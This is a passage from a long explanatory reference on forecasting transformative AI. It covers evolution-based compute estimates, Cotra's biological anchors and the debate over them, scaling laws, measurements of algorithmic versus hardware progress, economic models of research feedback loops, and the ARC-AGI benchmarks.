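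A programmer simulating evolution to produce intelligence would not have to repeat its waste. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, so selection often worked against them. An engineer could reward intelligence directly and set tests that get harder in small steps. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and found no good basis for choosing between them. Savings of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce the least demanding simulation to 10⁹ operations a second, which any phone can do, while savings of 5 would leave it out of reach.

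So the amount of computation needed to do without a theory could be anything from trivial to impossible. Reducing that amount also takes some understanding, though much less than a theory of mind, because somebody has to work out which tests select for intelligence and which details of a neuron can be left out.

The estimate covers only the neurons. A programmer would also have to simulate a physically realistic world, which evolution already had. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best training world would closely resemble nature, but if it had to be accurate down to the smallest particles, simulating it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

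### Whether evolution was lucky

Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved, so people may not be able to infer which case they are in from the fact that it evolved here. If it is that rare, a programmer who reran evolution once would almost certainly not get it, and would have to simulate an enormous number of planets.

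How much we can infer from the fact depends on an unsettled problem about how observers should reason. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, ten people come into existence, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people do, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know these rules and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the "self-sampling assumption", you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. After heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% of people are, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the "self-indication assumption", your existence is also evidence for outcomes with more people in them. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you look at the room number, so the two factors cancel and the odds are 50:50.

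The self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that many more planets would then have people like us. This would outweigh almost any evidence from biology, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little. Someone who uses only the self-sampling assumption has to look in the evolutionary record for things that observers were not bound to find.

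The best evidence of this kind is intelligence that evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch food from a tube, without training. These abilities evolved separately, so they were probably not very unlikely once simple nervous systems existed. But Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once, as did human-level intelligence, so either step could have been a fluke. They conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve, but not all of them.

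### What scaling laws predict

By 2020 researchers had a much cheaper kind of search than evolution, because backpropagation replaced random changes with directed ones. The results improved with remarkable regularity. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the prediction error fell along a smooth curve as models, data and compute grew. When they divided the compute well between model and data, the error was proportional to

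C^(−0.05)

where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowered the error by about 11%.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Kaplan's group had advised spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models and concluded that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion. They fitted the equation for prediction error given at the start of this reference, with N parameters and D tokens:

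L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

To test it, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used about as much compute as DeepMind had spent on Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The equation gives an error of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla did perform better, answering about 67.5% of the questions correctly on a broad set of exams, compared with 60% for Gopher.

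An error of 1.99 means that the model typically gives the token that actually comes next a probability of 13.6%, and an error of 1.94 raises this to 14.4%. Nobody could have told from the scaling law that such a small change would be worth seven points in an exam. The law predicts how well a model will predict text. It doesn't explain which abilities produce the improvement, how low the error must go before a model can run a research project, or whether text prediction leads there. It is more like the Wright brothers' measurements of wings than a theory of flight. It was still extremely useful, because a company could test small models and know roughly what error it would get by spending a hundred times as much.

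### Cotra's biological anchors

In her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, she asked when some project would be able to afford to train a single model that would be transformative when run in many copies.

She first estimated how much compute this would take with the methods of 2020. The human brain is the only working example, so she compared the training of a model with various ways in which nature "trained" the brain. She called these comparisons anchors and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it:

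| Anchor | What training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About what one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain's processing power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
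| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all these figures are much too low. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Cotra thought the direct calculation for the lifetime anchor gave too low a figure, because things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. It also implied that some existing systems had a good chance of being transformative, and they plainly weren't. So she raised the figure and gave it little weight.

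Cotra's estimate of the computation done by evolution assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. Her total of 10⁴¹ operations over a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds) works out to about 3,000 operations a second for each animal, or around ten for each of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans*. Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates for a run of one year. If their least demanding version needs 10³⁴ operations a second, its total is about 3 × 10⁴¹, close to Cotra's.

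**Neural networks.** These three anchors carry most of the weight, and they come from a product:

compute = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading. The number of examples comes from scaling laws, since bigger networks need more data. The middle term is the "horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This feedback is immediate when a model is predicting the next word, but might take months when it is learning to run a company.

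In round numbers, with 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and 10¹³ examples, training takes 10³² FLOP if each example lasts 1,000 seconds and 10³⁵ if each lasts a million. Cotra considered this length, the horizon, her largest source of uncertainty, and nothing in biology determines it.

**Genome.** This anchor treats the parameters as genes, which evolution tests over an animal's whole life, so one example lasts for years. It requires less computation than the long-horizon network because a genome has so few bytes.

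Cotra's forecast treats better ideas as reductions in the compute required. She assumed that improved algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. With a halving every three years, a requirement of 10³⁷ FLOP in 2020 would fall to about 10³⁶ by 2030. She also assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

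For each year, she then calculated the probability that the affordable compute would exceed the compute required. This probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she gave 2050 as her median.

This is probably the clearest statement of the view that computation can replace theory. Someone who thinks theory is required would disagree by moving nearly all the probability from the six anchors to the last 10%, where no figure in the table is enough. The anchors can't disprove that position, because all but one rest on the assumption that training a big enough network would work.

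### The dispute over the anchors

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He had written about the singularity since the 1990s and as a teenager had made his own hardware-based forecast, which he now found embarrassing. He saw Cotra's report as the latest in a line of failed attempts that began with Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

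Yudkowsky's main objection was that brains and machines use computation too differently for us to learn much about one from the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison seriously only because they don't know the details. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps one after another, and some problems take much less computation to solve that way.

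Yudkowsky thought that the hardware needed for AI depends on how much people know, and falls as they learn more, but he did not claim that AI must wait for a theory of mind. Good had described this trade-off between ingenuity and the number of components in the 1960s. Yudkowsky complained that forecasters can plot the growth of hardware but have no graph of the growth of knowledge, and don't know how much hardware each level of knowledge requires.

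Yudkowsky also thought that a steady reduction in the computation required was a poor way to represent new ideas. If algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, then someone using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo's play with 8 to 16 times its computing power. He found this absurd, since deep learning had barely begun in 2006. This seems to me his strongest objection to the arithmetic, but it doesn't support the claim that AI requires new theory of the mind. The new ideas of 2006 to 2016 were mostly about how to train networks, and they made AI come sooner.

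Karnofsky had already defended the method on more modest grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training in Cotra's estimate. Companies would more probably combine many narrower systems and improve their designs along the way. He also listed possibilities that the forecast leaves out. Training data for some crucial tasks may be very hard to get, and some tasks may not be learnable by any amount of trial and error. A breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could instead make most of the training unnecessary.

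He used the anchors to set bounds. On Cotra's figures, by 2060 a project could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore put the chance of transformative AI by then at 50%, and had trouble understanding anyone who went below 25% or above 75%. He gave at least 10% by 2036 and about two thirds by 2100. He answered Yudkowsky similarly, arguing that if a method that needs a lot of computation would work, people will get there by that method or by one that needs less.

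That reply holds only if the method would succeed, because a method that needs vast computation doesn't otherwise set an upper bound. Yudkowsky doubted that it would succeed, too. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far above GPT-3. The evolution anchor avoids this doubt because evolution did succeed, but the worry about luck still applies, and the amount of computation needed to simulate a world is unknown.

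*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computing but greatly underestimated how quickly new ideas would improve algorithms. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but later estimates put the gain at about 200%. She had warned readers that, of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

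Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model allowed for AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put newer growth estimates into Davidson's model in 2025, the median moved to 2030. The essay also finds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by 2026, although he was right to think that Cotra's dates were too late. None of this confirms the anchors, because a forecast can be right about the growth of compute and still be wrong about how much is enough.

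### A trillion times more compute

In "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo set biology aside and asked what people could build with 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute. He imagined that every computer magically became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory to match, and that AI research then continued for about five years with the ideas researchers really had. Projects that used 10²³ FLOP in reality would have used 10³⁵.

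He sketched several things they might try:

- Train one enormous network on a whole library of video games and on the text of the internet.
- Scale up a language model far beyond GPT-3, then train it further to do useful work.
- Evolve artificial creatures in a simulated world and select them for intelligence.
- Let programs design machines by testing vast numbers of them in detailed physical simulations.
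- Scan a brain roughly, and search for the missing settings until the model behaves properly.

The last of these would use computation to work around the missing connection strengths that are delaying brain emulation. Kokotajlo thought it very likely that at least one such project would produce transformative AI. In Cotra's table, the anchors with medians below 10³⁵ carry 60% of the weight, so her figures support the same conclusion, but less strongly.

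The thought experiment separates two kinds of sceptic. Some think that all five projects would fail even with a trillion times the compute, because an idea is missing. Others expect one to succeed, which means that enough computation can make up for the missing idea, and the remaining question is how soon that much will be available. But the fairy would give researchers more than hardware, because they would spend those years running experiments that are impossible in our world and would learn from them, much as Moravec expected engineers with strong engines to learn about lift. The fairy also supplies no extra data, which matters most for the language model.

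### How long the wait would be

If the idea does have a price, the waiting time is easy to calculate:

years = log(compute needed ÷ compute of the largest run now) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Suppose that the largest run now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that training compute grows 5 times a year, and that a transformative model would need 10³³ FLOP with today's methods. The gap is a factor of 2 million, so the wait is

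log(2,000,000) ÷ log(5) ≈ 9.0 years

If algorithms also become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the wait falls to 5.4 years. Reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP, the evolution anchor's figure, takes 20.5 years with hardware alone and 12.2 years with better algorithms as well. These growth rates are assumptions. If compute grows only 3.6-fold a year, the figure in the Astral Codex Ten essay, the first wait becomes 11.3 years with hardware alone, or 6.1 years with better algorithms as well.

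Misjudging the computation needed by a factor of 100 million therefore shifts the forecast date by only 7 to 11 years, as long as growth continues. This is why the choice of anchor affects the date less than it seems to, and why Cotra's error about algorithms mattered so much. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts the blogger Nostalgebraist's complaint that her model was little more than a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. That is too harsh, but enough exponential growth would meet almost any finite need for computation.

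Such growth may not last, because most of it comes from spending. Suppose the largest run now costs $100 million and, as Cotra assumed, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years. To grow compute 5 times a year, a company must spend about 3.8 times as much each year. After six years the run costs $300 billion, about 1% of the output of the United States, which was Cotra's limit. If spending stops growing there, compute grows only as fast as prices fall, and 10³³ FLOP takes about 23 years instead of 9. With cheaper hardware alone, 10⁴¹ FLOP would never become affordable, because Cotra expected prices to level off after a millionfold fall. If algorithms also keep improving threefold each year, the project that needs 10³³ FLOP finishes before spending reaches that limit. So even if the problem is treated as one of computation, the date depends heavily on new ideas for better algorithms.

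The calculation also works only if the amount of computation needed is finite. If no amount of training would find the missing idea, faster growth doesn't help. Even a finite amount can be out of reach. At growth of 15 times a year, each extra factor of ten takes about ten months. If intelligence evolves on only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a blind search that had to make up for those odds would take about 850 more years of uninterrupted growth, and long before then it would need more computers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

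## How much progress came from hardware and how much from ideas (2013 to 2026)

Every forecast in the last section depends heavily on how fast better methods reduce the need for compute. Researchers have been measuring that rate since 2013, and their results give a rough answer to the older disagreement between Moravec, who thought hardware determined the rate of progress, and McCarthy, who thought ideas did.

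### Holding performance fixed

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a finding by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. If chips doubled in power every two years, hardware improved about 11-fold over the same period.

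Gains from methods and from compute multiply, so their shares have to be worked out with logarithms:

share due to ideas = log(gain from methods) ÷ [log(gain from methods) + log(growth in compute)]

If methods become 10 times as efficient while compute grows 100-fold, ideas account for a third of the progress, because they contribute one of the three factors of ten. "Ideas" here means everything except compute, including better training data.

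Katja Grace made the first broad comparison in 2013, covering six areas that included chess, Go, physics simulation and logic problems. For the two games, she estimated how much playing strength each doubling of hardware adds and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* quotes her as saying that gains from algorithms were "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large as those from hardware". By that estimate, ideas account for between a third and a half of the progress. She advised treating the figures as optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

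In 2022 Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. They attributed between 49% and 94% of the improvement to computing power, depending on the field. They also found that computing power had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains. Thorstad (2024) emphasizes this second finding in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted an extended version of the error equation to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts their total gain from better methods at about 22,000-fold, while compute grew by seven orders of magnitude. On those figures, ideas account for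 38% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale.

More recent figures give similar shares. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and that methods have become 2 to 6 times as efficient each year. These rates put the share of progress due to ideas between 30% and 53%. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes the share is half. In most of these estimates, hardware accounts for at least half of the progress and ideas for at least a quarter.

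### Why the yearly rate is disputed

The yearly rate of algorithmic progress in language models is less settled than it looks, because similar estimates describe somewhat different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that put the halving time between 6 and 8 months, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. One of them is based on the falling price of running open models, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured the compute needed to train a model.

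Two analyses from December 2025 gave higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Its estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave a much higher median gain of 16-fold a year. The author expected about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

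Part of the gap arises because MIRI measured "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Later companies can learn from the leader's published methods, and sometimes train on its model's answers, so catching up may be much easier than getting there first. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post also thought the estimate was too high because makers of newer models are more likely to tune them to the tests, and because test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained in step-by-step reasoning. The author replied that such training is a form of algorithmic progress, but conceded that these models may use more compute to answer each question, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

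The estimates also rest on limited observations and doubtful statistical assumptions, according to Epoch AI, which warns that relaxing some of those assumptions could change a result by nearly a factor of ten. The models with the most compute often have the best methods too, so it is hard to tell which made them better.

The table shows how much this matters. The last column assumes that training compute grows fivefold each year. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* takes the computer vision figure from earlier research, and the second row comes from experiments described below.

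| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Share due to ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Prediction error of language models | 2.8× (1.8 to 5.3) | 39% (27 to 51%) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | The same, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1× | 32% |
| Computer vision | Recognising images | 2.5× (1.8 to 6.0) | 36% (26 to 53%) |
| MIRI | Catching up on benchmarks | 20× (2 to 200) | 65% (30 to 77%) |

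### Ideas that need large computers

All these shares assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, while trying to trace efficiency gains to particular ideas, that the transformer saves a larger proportion on larger runs.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time. In a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. It needed 1.44 times as much compute with an older way of encoding word order, 1.17 times as much with an older activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output), and 1.67 times as much with an older optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Different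 schedules for the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design, gives a predicted total of 21.7 times. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern system directly with the LSTM, they measured a gain of only 7.9 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates the modern engine's importance. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they could not test, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100 times, far short of 22,000.

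They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results for each. With C as training compute, and after subtracting an error of 1.9 that they took to be unavoidable, the curves were

LSTM: error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: error = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal shows how many times less compute a transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with C:

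saving ≈ C^0.28 ÷ 4,200

This comes to about 7 times when the LSTM uses 10¹⁶ FLOP, 49 times at 10¹⁹ and 340 times at 10²². (The savings quoted near the start of this reference are stated for the transformer's compute, so they look larger at the same number of FLOP.)

The curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better design. That is far outside the range of the experiments, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the 1-MIPS computers that Moravec said AI researchers used until 1990 would have taken nearly four months to do that many operations, if one instruction counts as one FLOP, so someone who had thought of the transformer in 1980 could have tested it fairly and rejected it.

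This means that the question of how much progress came from ideas has no single answer. Suppose a laboratory moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a transformer trained with 10²². If it changes the design first, the new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 7 and accounts for 12% of the total gain. If it buys the hardware first, the same change reduces the compute needed by a factor of 340 and accounts for 37%. Both orders have the same starting point and result, so there is no reason to prefer either percentage.

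Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of it comes from the switch to transformers and another 16% from Chinchilla's recipe for dividing compute between model and data, which also matters more at larger scales. The extrapolation is long because their largest models had about 29 million parameters, and the 2023 runs used tens of thousands of times as much compute. Even with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, making the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger changes the total to 485 or about 36,000. The total is therefore much less certain than the finding that the gain grows with scale.

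It also explains how measured progress can continue without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of transformer with more compute each year. Its methods seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that some improvements did little or even did harm at small scale, although the transformer was worth 10 to 50 times as much compute at large scale. Researchers may therefore need large computers to discover that an idea is good. Laboratories do use much of their compute for such tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into the final training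 of its models.

They also suggest a reason to be careful with the scale finding. Researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because they expected computers to keep getting larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for ideas that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

### A formula for research

Moravec's model of a thousand researchers lacked a production function, the formula that Robin Hanson asked him for in 1998. Economists have since proposed one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort F as

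F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of thinking that goes into it, by people or by machines. The constant γ sets how much weight compute has. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one input can stand in for the other. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

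A small example shows what σ does. Start with K = L = 1 and γ = ½, so that F = 1, and then increase the thinking while compute stays the same:

| Thinking multiplied by | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | about 250,000 | 1,000 | 2.00 |

If σ is 2, a million times as many researchers can make up for having no new computers, perhaps by designing better experiments. If σ is ½, that many researchers can never more than double the research effort, because they spend their time waiting for results. Thorstad makes the same point with an algorithm. If nine tenths of its running time can be cut to nothing but the last tenth can't be shortened, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast.

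The formula treats compute and thinking symmetrically, so with σ at ½, a million times the hardware and no more thinking would also at most double the research effort. A low σ would therefore count against both the view that hardware is enough and the view that clever machines can improve themselves without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies spend money. Over the past decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should have responded by using much more compute per person. If compute halves in price relative to wages, the ratio of compute to staff should rise by a factor of 2^σ. From 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they found σ = 2.58, which means compute and thinking are good substitutes.

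They then changed one assumption. Realistic experiments need more compute as models grow, so the useful input may be the number of experiments close to the size of the best current model, rather than raw compute. With that change, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model behind the estimate, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

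The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and the second estimate depends on that number. The later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training suggests that the ratio is very uncertain, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of research.

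Still, the second version seems closer to how the work is done, given what Gundlach and colleagues found. A researcher who wants to know whether an idea works at 10²² FLOP can't find out just by analyzing runs at 10¹⁶ more carefully. Better extrapolation from small runs would reduce the need for large ones, and scaling laws have already done so to some extent.

### Harder ideas and faster researchers

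Each new idea may also take more research than the last. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they got less than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because spending on semiconductor research grew enormously, while the productivity of that research fell 18-fold. Thorstad's argument resembles Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, but it includes measurements of the slowdown.

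He expects AI to follow the pattern even if machines do the research, because the scarcity of easy ideas "is a feature of problems, not agents". Progress in language models fits this so far. Efficiency has improved fairly steadily while the leading laboratories have doubled or tripled their staff each year, so each researcher now contributes less. A contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives a sense of how much work each gain takes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents*, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average of 4.4% each. The research group METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1% took people about 16 hours, and two leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

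But harder ideas stop an intelligence explosion only if the supply of research effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition as a loop. Better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort finds better methods. Progress speeds up without any extra hardware or people if

return to research × extra research per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

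They fill in the terms like this:

1. The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Ideas becoming harder to find is already included in this number.
2. Capability is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Multiplying efficiency by ten adds about 15 points, so a 1% gain adds 0.065.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because a 15% gain in efficiency adds about one more point.

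The actual figure comes from Anthropic staff's own report that AI made them four times as productive, which is probably too high. The company's models had gained 16 points since a time when the benefit was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, each point leads to a little over half a point more, so the effect dies away. Even so, if the terms stayed constant, the loop would eventually more than double the benefit of any new hardware.

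Their conclusion depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. They assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. With that rate and all else equal, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so progress would already be feeding on itself. With Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated rate of 2.1 times a year, the threshold rises to about 23%. Nobody can therefore tell from these data whether AI has crossed the threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback loop is getting stronger.

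Scale-dependence could also break the loop. In an extreme example, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving it again to 1,000 has no effect unless T also increases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes another possible obstacle. If research consists of tasks that all have to be done, making AI cheaper at the tasks it can already do helps less and less, and progress depends on how quickly AI learns the tasks that only people can do now.

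Thorstad's remaining argument is weaker. He infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware from Thompson's results, in which exponentially more computing brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Whether growth in intelligence looks linear or exponential also depends on the unit, and nobody has a natural unit of intelligence. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks anyone who predicts explosive growth to say what will be growing.

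### Where the counted ideas came from

None of these studies was designed to test whether AI needs philosophy, psychology or neuroscience. They count any change that saves compute, whoever thought of it. But the list that Gundlach and colleagues compiled can be used to investigate where the changes came from.

Most of the ideas look like engineering, and none is plainly a product of philosophy. One common way of dividing text into tokens began as a method of data compression. Optimisers come from applied mathematics, and the Chinchilla recipe came from training hundreds of models and fitting a curve to the results. In 2020 Noam Shazeer introduced the activation function credited with a 1.17-fold gain. He offered no explanation of why it worked and attributed its success to "divine benevolence".

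Two items have some connection with the study of the mind. "Mixture of experts", which sends each input to a few specialised parts of a network, goes back to a 1991 paper. Two of its authors worked in MIT's department of brain and cognitive sciences. Gundlach and colleagues credit the technique with a factor of about 2. The other item is the transformer, which relies on attention, a mechanism that lets a model weigh every earlier word when it predicts the next one. The term "attention" comes from psychology, and Hassabis and colleagues counted attention among the ideas AI owes to the study of the brain. But the engineers who introduced this form of attention in 2014 were trying to solve a practical problem in machine translation, where networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers.

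The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether psychologists or machine translation researchers get the credit for attention. If psychologists do, the sciences of mind contributed to the largest gain on the list, 72% of the total that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Otherwise, those sciences contributed very little after 2012. Either way, nobody needed a theory of how people attend to things, because the mechanism is a weighted average whose weights the network learns.

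These measurements also leave out anything older than their starting point. Gundlach and colleagues compare later systems with an LSTM of the kind available in 2012, which already used artificial neurons and learned by backpropagation. Most of the ideas from neuroscience that Hassabis and colleagues describe were already part of that baseline, so the 22,000 and 3,360 figures don't include their contribution.

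The measurements also could not easily detect the floor on methods that the theory requirement implies, because the saving is undefined for any ability that older methods never reach. In a related check, Gundlach and colleagues let the unavoidable error vary when they fitted their curves, and it came out close to 1.9 for the LSTM, an early transformer and a modern one. If each design had its own floor, these values should have differed. But the check could not have revealed a floor a few tenths higher, because even the best of these small models were still about 2 above that level by the fitted curves.

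## Whether the strongest systems still lack an idea (2024 to 2026)

If current methods have a fundamental limit, models should fail to gain some ability however large they grow. Until 2024, a good candidate was the ability to solve the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run such tests, reports that five years of growth in language models brought little progress on these puzzles. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on them in March 2026.

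OpenAI's o1 and o3 made the first real progress in late 2024. They write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI had trained them to do this well. So the critics were right that larger models were not enough and an idea was missing. But the foundation traces the idea to 2022, when researchers outside OpenAI got better answers from GPT-3 by making it work in steps. OpenAI took about two years to build this method into its models, and nobody had to explain human reasoning first.

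### Games without instructions

The foundation released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a handful of possible actions and gets no instructions, so it must find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score for each level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of actions that a typical successful human player needed and a is the number that the model used. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. This penalises a program that simply tries everything.

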